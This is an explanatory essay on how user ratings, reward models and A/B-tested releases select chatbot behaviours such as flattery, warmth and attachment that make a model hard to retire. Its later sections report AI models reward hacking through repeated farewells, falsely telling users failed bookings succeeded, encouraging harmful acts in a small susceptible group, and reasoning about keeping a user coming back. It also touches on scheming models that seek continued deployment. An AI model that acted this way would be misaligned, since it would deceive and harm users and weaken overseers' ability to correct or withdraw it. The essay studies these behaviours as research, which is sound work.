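# How user feedback selects AI behaviors that keep people using the AI

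## Chatbot updates, user feedback and selection without goals

The companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT adjust or replace the underlying language model every few weeks or months. They decide what to keep based partly on which answers users rate well, which of two versions they prefer, and how many of them come back the next day. A way of answering that users like is more likely to survive into the next version than one that annoys them. Over many rounds, this amounts to a form of selection on the model's behavior. Some of the behaviors it favors, such as flattery or a warm and confiding tone, can also make a model hard to withdraw. Two episodes at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, drew attention to the subject. In April 2025, the company rolled back an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it flattered users. In 2025 and 2026, users campaigned against the same model's retirement,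 meaning its withdrawal from the app, from the programming interface (API) that outside developers use, or from both.

### How a company changes a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a base model. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says that in the first phase of training the model receives the beginning of a book, a news article or a piece of code and learns to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no consistent manner of its own. Later training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant and gives it a consistent manner.

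OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. Trainers first tune the base model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. Each score is a reward signal. OpenAI combines several, which measure whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behavior (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. A score based on what users do, such as clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, is a user-feedback signal.

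The weights on these signals matter as much as the signals themselves. In the simplest case, the total reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is one signal and each w is its weight. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering answer to the same question scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on approval, the candid answer gets the higher reward, 0.80 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering answer gets the higher reward, 0.75 to 0.65, and training will push the model toward flattery even though no engineer asked for it.

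A new version then goes through tests. Offline evaluations are fixed sets of problems in mathematics, coding and conversation, which OpenAI treats as a proxy for usefulness. Staff with long experience of the models chat with the candidate and report how it feels, which the company calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations can block a launch, although in early 2025 they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version while the rest keep the old one, and compares ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers may build many candidates from slightly different recipes and that only a handful reach live users. If the results look good, the company releases the winner to everyone. It can also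 make smaller changes overnight by editing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation.

Users therefore influence a chatbot during training, when their ratings can reinforce or discourage single answers, and before release, when their ratings and habits can decide which finished version is chosen. An A/B test accepts or rejects a version as a whole, so a version accepted for its better coding can also have a trait that nobody examined.

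### What companies measure, and what they may get

Engagement is how much people use a product, counted in messages, sessions or time. Retention is the share of users who come back within a set period, such as a day or a week. The two can differ, since someone may return every morning to ask a chatbot one question, or talk to it all night and never open it again. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company does not measure success by time spent but does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that the product is useful.

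Repeated use of a chatbot may show that people want what it offers, but it may also reflect habit or loneliness. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) criticizes recommender systems, the programs that choose what a social media feed displays, for treating clicks and viewing time as evidence of what people want, when the same people might want something else on reflection. The product also helps form users' preferences. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies, so repeated use is poor evidence of a fixed, independent taste.

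Sycophancy is the best-known behavior that can raise approval without helping anyone. Its usual definitions include a motive. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects entries from five dictionaries, all of which mention the flatterer's hope of gain, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic AI as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. It is more useful here to leave the cause open and define sycophancy as agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than truth or the user's interest warrants.

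Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that thirty literary agents have turned down her first novel, and asks whether to spend her $8,000 of savings on printing it herself. A candid answer might be: "I'd wait. Thirty refusals suggest that something in the opening pages isn't working, and you may never get that money back. I'd first ask two readers who don't know you for feedback, and revise." A sycophantic answer might be: "Thirty rejections only show how far ahead of the market you are. You have a rare voice, and betting on yourself is never a waste. Shall we plan the launch party?" The second answer endorses the plan, praises a book the model hasn't seen and invites another message. She may well give it a thumbs up that evening, and that rating won't reflect any regret she feels about the printing bill a year later.

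*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates agreement, which is adopting the user's position, from praise, which is rating the user or the user's work highly; a model can do either without the other. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes a less obvious form, social sycophancy, as excessive protection of the user's "face", the self-image a person tries to keep up in conversation. A model can protect it by withholding a correction, without giving a compliment.

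Attachment is a user's emotional or practical bond with one particular model that makes a substitute feel like a loss. The idea comes from attachment theory in psychology, which holds that people seek out protective figures when distressed and suffer when the bond breaks. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) applies this theory to the endings of relationships with AI companions. To measure attachment, the questionnaire in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) asks people whether they could imagine becoming restless if someone prohibited them from using their companion, while *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) relies mainly on the sadness users report when conversations end. A survey described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) gives some support to the idea that attachment is more than strong liking.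 Users of Replika, a companion app, expected about as much disappointment at losing their companion as at losing a favorite brand or car, but considerably more mourning, with only the loss of a beloved pet ranking higher.

Such bonds can lead to entrenchment, which happens when a system's own behavior makes it harder to change or remove. A three-year contract also makes a model harder to remove, but this isn't entrenchment in this sense, because the contract would have the same effect however the model behaved.

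### Selection at three levels

Selection is the process by which some variants become more common because of their effects, whether or not anyone intends those effects. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. The argument requires no particular mechanism of inheritance and applies to any entities that meet the conditions. One of Lewontin's examples is RNA, a molecule with no aims, copying itself in a test tube. When experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, the ordinary molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the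 substance was present.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith later amended the recipe in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), pointing out that a trait can spread if it is heritable, even where fitness is not. Variation need not be random, so engineers' deliberate adjustments qualify. Biological theory does not depend on the distinction between natural and artificial selection, so a process still counts as selection when people at a company do the choosing.

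The three conditions can hold for chatbots at three levels. The third level involves personas as well as models. A persona is a recognizable character that a language model plays, and it can recur across conversations and models.

| Level | Variation | Differential success | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A response pattern within training | Different answers to the same prompt | Higher combined reward | The adjusted parameters |
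| A candidate version before release | Versions made from different recipes | Better test results, ratings and returns | Recipes, data and feedback that engineers reuse |
| A model or persona across generations | Models and characters with different manners | Longer service, more users, more text in circulation | Later models' training on earlier models' output or on text about them |

Selection without goals fits AI most closely within training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies the idea to "cognitive patterns", computations inside a model that influence its actions. A pattern can be entirely rote and still gain influence when the behavior it produces causes training to strengthen it. In one of the essay's examples, a circuit makes grabbing more likely whenever trash is in view, and training strengthens the circuit if grabbing trash earns reward.

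Candidate versions are a harder case because it is unclear whether they inherit traits from earlier versions. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which disease kills one type faster than another and no one reproduces. The mix of types changes, but he regards such culling as only part of evolution by natural selection. An A/B test that discards all candidates but one is also culling. It becomes selection in the full sense if the winner shapes the next batch. OpenAI describes each update as involving new post-training, so a trait may have to be passed on through reused recipes and data to survive. The selection pressure is also weak. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* describes release decisions based on user retention as a small-scale evolutionary process, but acknowledges that each proposed update yields only one bit of information, accept or reject.

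*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) argues that AI lineages already replicate through deployment and through distillation (training one model on another's output), vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. It notes that none of this requires an intention to reproduce. The paper models the consequences mathematically, so it cannot establish how strong the effect is in any existing chatbot. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), distinguishes Darwinian selection among existing variants from Lamarckian inheritance, in which learned improvements are passed on to later models (named after the old theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquired in life). Chatbot development involves both processes.

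### The claim, and two others that resemble it

On the goal-free reading of a system's persistence, a behavior can spread among chatbots because it prolongs the use of the models that show it, even though none of those models represents that outcome. For this explanation to hold, the behavior would have to be rarer if users had not responded with ratings or return visits. Finding a chatbot that flatters is therefore not enough, since human writing is full of flattery and a base model could have learned it there before any user gave feedback.

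A model that plans to stay in use differs from one that flatters users out of rote habit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the term "deployment influence seeker" for an AI that wants to be selected as an end in itself. *The behavioral selection model* describes schemers, which would seek to remain in use for the sake of some further goal. In an ordinary conversation, either might give the same compliments as a model with a rote habit. But if a capable planner learned that flattery now gets models withdrawn, it should stop flattering, whereas a rote habit should continue until training weakens it. It may still be hard to determine whether a model has goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contrasts researchers who attribute goals wherever this helps predict behavior with others who look for distinct states inside the model, and it concludes that goal-directedness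 cannot be measured objectively. It remains disputed whether selection is enough to explain the known cases.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines comments from users, many of whom believed that sycophancy was a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged. Some thought instead that users' own collective behavior had shaped it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), however, OpenAI refers to a commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. It also admits that training can inadvertently teach behavior it did not want.

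A chatbot's flattery can fall somewhere between design and accident. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, so its managers plainly wanted people to return. Managers can want that without wanting flattery, or even thinking of it. The company then has the goal, and selection produces behavior that serves it. This is compatible with the goal-free reading, under which the model has no goal but the company may.

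### The loop

Put in order, the process has seven links:

1. Behavior: a model answers in a certain manner, for example by validating whatever plan a user brings.
2. Rating or return: users approve of the answers, or come back more often.
3. Update or release: the company trains on the approval, or chooses the version with the better numbers.
4. Wider use: the behavior reaches the whole user base, which produces the next round of ratings and returns.
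5. Attachment: some users come to rely on this model in particular.
6. Resistance to removal: when the company changes or retires the model, those users protest, cancel subscriptions or ask for it back, and removal becomes more expensive.
7. Influence on successors: the company imitates the old model's manner to satisfy them, or later models learn it from training data.

The first four links can repeat without anyone becoming attached to anything. They can also distort their own measurements by changing who uses the system. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts users with extreme views and drives away moderate ones. A recommendation system's measured performance can improve as a result, because the remaining users like what they get. Similarly, if a chatbot irritated its more skeptical users and they left,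 its average rating could rise.

Attachment, resistance and influence on successors work more slowly and depend on deliberate choices by users who campaign and managers who give way or refuse. Success at one stage also doesn't guarantee success at the next. The April 2025 update did well with users in the A/B test, but the company withdrew it before most people could have grown attached to it.

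## How user ratings become training reward

When a user gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs up, the company stores the rating with the conversation for later training. It often trains a second model to predict such ratings, then uses the predictions to score new answers during reinforcement learning. Each step can lose some of what the user meant by the rating.

### Who rates

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer by pressing and holding it. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. Hearts are more common in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and what Meta calls "AI bonding", and users often leave one on the last message as a friendly way to end the chat. Someone who looks up a tax deadline and leaves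 adds no rating to the training data. The model that everybody uses is therefore trained on ratings that come disproportionately from emotional conversations.

Researchers found early on that ratings were scarce. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) put several chatbots online with buttons for voting answers up or down, and gathered about 46,000 exchanges. They encouraged people to vote, but voting was a burden, and people did it too rarely for the votes to make a good training signal. A bot trained on the votes got no more upvotes than bots trained on other signals. The researchers came to prefer signs of enjoyment in users' replies, such as positive sentiment, because they could look for these in every reply. A large company can collect more ratings because it has more users, but this doesn't make the people who leave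 ratings any more typical. Meta's training set contained 100,000 hearts, which at one per thousand messages implies about 100 million messages.

Companies also pay annotators to rate answers. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these annotators follow written guidelines and compare two answers to the same prompt. Users follow no guidelines, normally see one answer, and judge their own conversation. Meta argues for using user feedback because annotators may not care about the same things as ordinary users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on user feedback can make a model behave differently with different kinds of user. A user's messages reveal a good deal about the user, whereas a model usually has no information about the annotator who will grade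 its answer.

### From ratings to scores

A reward model is a language model that engineers have altered to output a number instead of text. When the data are comparisons, they usually train it with the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers one answer:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Training adjusts the scores until they make the observed choices as likely as possible. Equal scores mean that raters pick each answer half the time. A gap of 0.8 means that they pick the higher-scoring answer 69% of the time, and a gap of 1.0 means 73%.

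Users give hearts and thumbs to single answers, not pairs, so Meta trained a classifier rather than a model that learns from comparisons. It takes up to ten turns of conversation and estimates the probability that the latest answer will get a heart, which Han and colleagues call P[Love]. They trained it on a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, because hearts are so rare that the data would otherwise have contained almost none. On later conversations, the classifier scored an answer with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time. To test how much the lack of pairs mattered, they took a public set of comparisons, discarded one answer from each pair and trained on the remaining single labels. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 3%.

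More worryingly, the high-scoring answers were warm and empathetic, and many were farewells. The classifier was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. It also gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since people rarely react with a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, and Meta relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

Engineers then decide how much weight to give user ratings relative to other reward signals. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

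### What training does with the reward

Training a chatbot only to maximize reward would ruin it. When Jaques and colleagues rewarded a bot for asking questions, with no other constraint, it produced only questions, each as long as the system allowed, including "where did you say to me?". The standard remedy is to penalize the chatbot for drifting from the starting model.

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a given prompt, let π_old(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and let π_new(y) be the probability after training. The aim is to find the π_new that maximizes

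average reward − β × KL(π_new ‖ π_old).

Here KL is the average of ln(π_new(y)/π_old(y)) over the new model's answers, which is zero if nothing has changed, and β sets the price of moving away. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. This requires R(y) − β ln(π_new(y)/π_old(y)) to have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives the standard result:

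π_new(y) = π_old(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The new probability is thus proportional to the old one times exp(R/β). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same mathematics covers rewards from human preference and rewards from automatic checks of correctness. Only the source of R differs.

Z cancels when one compares two answers, so training multiplies the odds of answer a against answer b by exp((R(a) − R(b))/β). A one-point reward advantage multiplies the odds by 7.4 when β is 0.5 and by 1.6 when β is 2. As β approaches zero, the model gives only the highest-scoring answers among those it could already give. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that these answers can be narrow and exploit errors in the reward model.

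In an invented example, a user proposes a bad plan, and the model either agrees or answers candidly. It starts by agreeing 30% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. β is 0.5. The primary signal scores candor 1.0 higher than agreement, and the user-feedback signal scores agreement 0.8 higher than candor. The net advantage of agreement is 0.8 times the user weight minus 1.0 times the primary weight.

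| Primary and user weights | Net advantage of agreement | Odds multiply by | Agreement after one round | Agreement after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | −1.0 | 0.14 | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.82 | 26% | 14% |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | +0.26 | 1.68 | 42% | 85% |

If the weights sum to 1, the turning point is a user weight of about 0.56. With equal weights, just below that point, agreement falls from 30% to 26% during training. It would have fallen to 5% without the user signal, but an engineer who compared only the model before and after training might conclude that the signal was harmless.

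The last column of the table applies when each round starts from the model that the previous round produced, measures drift from that model, and uses the same reward. Every round then multiplies the odds by the same factor. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the general rule that k such rounds have the same solution as one round with β divided by k. In its experiments, the reward model's scores matched this rule, but true quality was significantly higher with repeated rounds than with a single round at a lower β, which the derivation can't explain.

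Biologists have long used the same equation. In the discrete replicator equation, as *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) writes it out, a type's new share of a population is its old share times its fitness, divided by the population's mean fitness:

x_new = x_old × f / f̄.

If the share x is the probability of an answer and the fitness f is exp(R/β), then the mean fitness f̄ equals Z, and the two formulas are identical. An answer that gets more reward than other answers makes up a growing share of the model's output, just as a type that leaves more offspring makes up a growing share of a population.

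"Selection" is a literal description of this training because competing answers meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, in addition to following the replicator equation. The equation alone would be weak evidence. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) points out that it describes any proportional growth with normalization, and that Bayesian inference has this form too, but so do many systems that are not cases of Bayesian inference. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) recounts how economists and physicists had already found the same dynamics in individual agents learning by trial and error.

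Real training only approximates the formula. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. When the rewards contain no noise, GRPO reduces to what the paper calls "pure selection", which shifts probability from below-average answers to above-average ones. But the formula treats every prompt separately, while a model uses the same parameters for all prompts. Rewarding agreement with a novelist may therefore change the answer an investor gets. The formula also cannot produce new answers, because an answer with zero probability stays at zero. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) describes this kind of process as selection without variation, which moves toward the fittest types and reduces diversity.

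The rounds may not compound at a real company. If each update starts over from a base model, as OpenAI's account suggests, the 85% in the table would overstate the effect of five updates.

The example also assumes that users' tastes stay fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let them change in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In their mathematical model, users pick their favorites from a generative model's outputs, the picks train the next model, and exposure to the outputs gradually changes what users like. If the training data include only these picks, the output with an initial advantage eventually dominates. Adding enough data from outside the loop makes the system reach the same end point wherever it starts.

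### Why raters favor agreement

The arithmetic matters only if ratings favor agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. They suggest two reasons. A rater who doesn't share the user's belief may still like the agreeing answer because it seems kinder and spares the user embarrassment. Or the rater may share the user's mistaken belief, and so think the agreeing answer is correct.

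When users rate their own conversations, they always judge the answers with their own misconceptions, which an independent annotator would only sometimes share. User feedback therefore looks worse than paid annotation, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback from the person who wrote the prompt produces more sycophantic models. They did not test this, but it would be useful to do so.

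Williams and colleagues give two reasons besides vanity that user ratings can be misleading. People rate an answer before they have experienced its consequences, and they can't see everything the chatbot did. If it fails to book a flight but tells the customer it succeeded, the customer may sincerely give it a thumbs up.

Shapira and colleagues work out when a biased reward leads to a more sycophantic model. In the notation used above, if the model starts out agreeing with a false belief with probability p, training changes that probability by

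p(1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) / Z,

where m_agree is the average of exp(R/β) over the agreeing answers and m_correct is the average over the correcting ones. In the third row of the table, this comes to 12 percentage points, the rise from 30% to 42%. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is undecided. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to just 1.7% under the same reward. Under weak optimization, the direction depends on which group of answers has the higher average reward. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can tip the balance even if the typical agreeing answer scores badly, because the exponential magnifies them.

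They then looked for such gaps in public reward models. For each factual question that came with a user's mistaken belief, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. As the gap predicted, optimizing for reward by choosing the highest-scoring of N answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts as N grew, and less common on the rest. The percentage may not carry over to live feedback, because the model was told whether to agree or correct and the reward models weren't those of a commercial chatbot, but the mechanism probably does.

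On most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward models scored corrections higher than agreement, and optimizing against those models made the answers more truthful. More preference data won't remove a bias that the raters share, but these results count against the stronger claim that no amount of it will cure sycophancy. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes that claim on the grounds that agreement is a surface feature that goes along with perceived quality, and that raters can't separate the two when they choose the better answer.

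Not all sycophancy starts with ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to follow five families of open models from the base model through post-training. Base models already shifted toward an answer that someone suggested in the prompt, and they gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Post-training mostly changed the size of this effect. But dropping a correct answer because the user objects was largely a product of post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answer. The released models dropped more than half of the correct answers that had only a narrow lead over the other options, and between 6% and 52% of those with the widest lead.

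Post-training includes more than preference rewards. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave way most after supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers, and less after later training on preferences. In the OLMo 2 family, it gave way more after every stage. Yao and colleagues can't say which part of the training was responsible. The example answers may have come from models that were themselves trained on preferences, in which case ratings would have had their effect through those earlier models. The models tested were mostly small and answered with a single letter, so the results are weak evidence about a long conversation about a business plan. Still, they make it hard to attribute a chatbot's flattery to user ratings without comparing it with a version trained without those ratings.

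### Meta's test with hearts

To make that comparison for hearts, Han and colleagues at Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on P[Love], the reward for hearts. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while helpfulness stayed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so training did not combine the rewards into one score for each answer. The model wrote four answers to every prompt, and training reinforced the best-scoring one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

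| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Violations in safety tests | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | none | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The percentage gains look large because hearts are rare. The aggressive version's 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The moderate version's gain is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 19%, and the true uncertainty is probably wider because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, though one person may send many.

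The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The length of answers hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. But the helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one.

Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one, so training on hearts led the model to say goodbye more often. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish, and one high-scoring reply to a user's greeting was a farewell. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through behavior that defeats the purpose of the score.

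The habit of saying goodbye is also a very clear case of selection without a goal. No engineer wanted it, and supposing that the model wished to say goodbye would not help explain it. The three versions differed only in the reward weight on hearts, and the habit was rarer when hearts earned no reward, so the comparison also meets the test for explaining the habit without a goal.

Yet the habit was bad for engagement, because a chatbot that asks fewer questions and ends conversations early does little to keep its users. Approval and continued use are different targets, and a model trained on one may do worse on the other. The study also doesn't report whether the versions agreed more with users' mistakes, so it shows selection for warmth and farewells but leaves open whether there was also selection for sycophancy in the narrower sense.

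Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point higher rate of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. These are correlations, and people who already liked the product may have been more likely both to give positive ratings and to return. P[Love] also predicted the results of live A/B tests. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in those tests. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using it, alongside other checks, to decide which versions to release, so the same predictor can serve as both a reward in training and a filter before launch.

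### Simulated users and the most susceptible 2%

Meta never gave hearts more than a minor weight, but Williams and colleagues had already studied in 2024 what happens when user feedback is the entire reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and used a language model to simulate the users. The simulated user rated the answers in each conversation from 1 to 10, from the user's point of view. It was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three of the four settings and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in the fourth, where Llama's reactions weren't realistic enough.

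Williams and colleagues trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses single answers labeled good or bad and needs neither pairs of answers nor a separate reward model. KTO raises the probability of the good answers relative to a reference model and lowers that of the bad ones. In each round, the current model held a batch of conversations and the simulated users scored them. The top-scoring sixteenth counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. KTO updated the model on both groups, and the updated model held the next batch.

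The four settings rewarded different kinds of misconduct:

- In therapy talk, users described a destructive urge, such as gambling, drinking or stealing, and rated encouragement highly. The model learned to encourage them. It told one simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit that selling the pharmacy's medicines was a temporary loan, and advised her on how to keep it from being noticed.
- In booking assistance, the booking tool always failed, and users could not see the error. The model learned to report a successful booking, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip.
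- In action advice, users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying cigarettes. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead.
- In political questions, the model learned to agree emphatically with whatever view the question implied, including extreme ones.

The starting model almost always behaved well, except in some cases in action advice, and under KTO, new behavior arises only through random variation in the answers. Harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds. The replicator equation makes this less surprising, because an answer initially given one time in a thousand needs only ten doublings of its odds to be given half the time. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version.

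Most people don't reward a therapist for recommending theft, so Williams and colleagues reran therapy talk with a mixed population. Most simulated users now rated good advice highly, but a minority, whose profiles described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded encouragement of harmful behavior. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group and give everyone else appropriate advice. In a further test, users were split evenly, and the only difference the model could see was whether their favorite color was red or blue. Only users who liked red rewarded harmful answers, and the model learned to treat the two groups differently even faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility.

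Experiments with simulated users can show that ordinary training finds and exploits such feedback even when it is rare, but not how many real people give it. The researchers wrote the prompts that made a user susceptible, and they made the booking tool fail every time. In action advice, users who did the harmful thing always had a good experience, which the researchers call unrealistic. Because copies of one model served as both chatbot and user, training may also have found quirks in Llama's ratings that no person shares. A company would normally include rewards for accuracy and safety, which these experiments left out. Testing on real people would have been expensive and, given the subject matter, hard to justify ethically. Williams and colleagues instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were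 right.

The experiments are more directly useful as a test of safety checks, because the researchers knew what the models had learned. They ran two standard sycophancy tests. One adds a remark such as "I think the answer is…" to quiz questions, and the other asks for comments on a poem, an argument or a solution that the user claims to like or to have written. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users. When 2% of the training users were susceptible, the model scored no differently from the original. The harmful answers depended on the model seeing a troubled person with a revealing profile, which neither test includes.

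Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with disappointing results. First, they mixed conventional safety data into every round of training, up to 75% of the total. In therapy talk, this did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have been falsely reassured. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini inspect the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, though no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead. The filter often missed subtle steering. In therapy talk and political questions, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by training on the borderline cases that remained.

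The researchers also asked a model trained on therapy talk to write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it endorsed methamphetamine to a man who was trying to stay off the drug. One of its reasons was "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy." Williams and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, and they had also pressed the model in its instructions to keep asking itself why it wanted what it wanted. Training could not have rewarded the model for making users return, because the reward in therapy talk was the rating of a single reply and no simulated user ever came back.

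## How return rates decide which model is released

Reward training selects among answers, but companies also select among finished versions of a model. At that stage they can measure whether people come back, which a rating of a single answer doesn't show. Of the candidates that pass the evaluations, everyone gets the one with the best ratings and return rates in the A/B test.

A company can choose a model without knowing which behaviors it is selecting. In August 2024, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o because ChatGPT users tended to prefer it in experiments. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that it would like to tell people exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and describing such differences was still an area of research.

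### The best of five candidates

Suppose a company tests several candidate models and releases the one with the highest return rate. The candidates differ in warmth, which the company doesn't measure. If warmer candidates tend to have higher return rates, the released model will tend to be warmer than the average candidate.

Let R be a candidate's return rate and W its warmth, each measured in standard deviations from the average of the candidates. If R and W are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

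W = ρR + e,

where e is the part of warmth that has nothing to do with return rates. Picking the highest R favors no particular value of e, so e averages zero among winners. The winner's expected warmth is therefore

ρ × m(k),

where m(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For five candidates, m(k) is 1.16. If ρ is 0.5, the winner is on average 0.58 standard deviations warmer than the candidates as a group. A version at that level is warmer than about 72% of them.

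| Candidates tested | Expected maximum, m(k) | Shift in warmth if ρ = 0.2 | Shift in warmth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

Luck plays a large part in any single release. With five candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the winner is less warm than the average candidate about 27% of the time. The drift becomes more reliable over repeated releases. If engineers build each new batch around the last winner, and the new candidates vary as much as the old ones did, the shifts add up. Five releases raise warmth by 2.9 standard deviations on average, and the chance that it hasn't risen falls to about 8%.

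That result assumes that each new batch varies around the previous winner. If the engineers instead return to the same starting recipe every time, each released version is still about 0.58 standard deviations warmer than its batch's average, but the drift doesn't accumulate. Real companies are probably somewhere in between, because they repeat post-training for each update but reuse much of what worked before.

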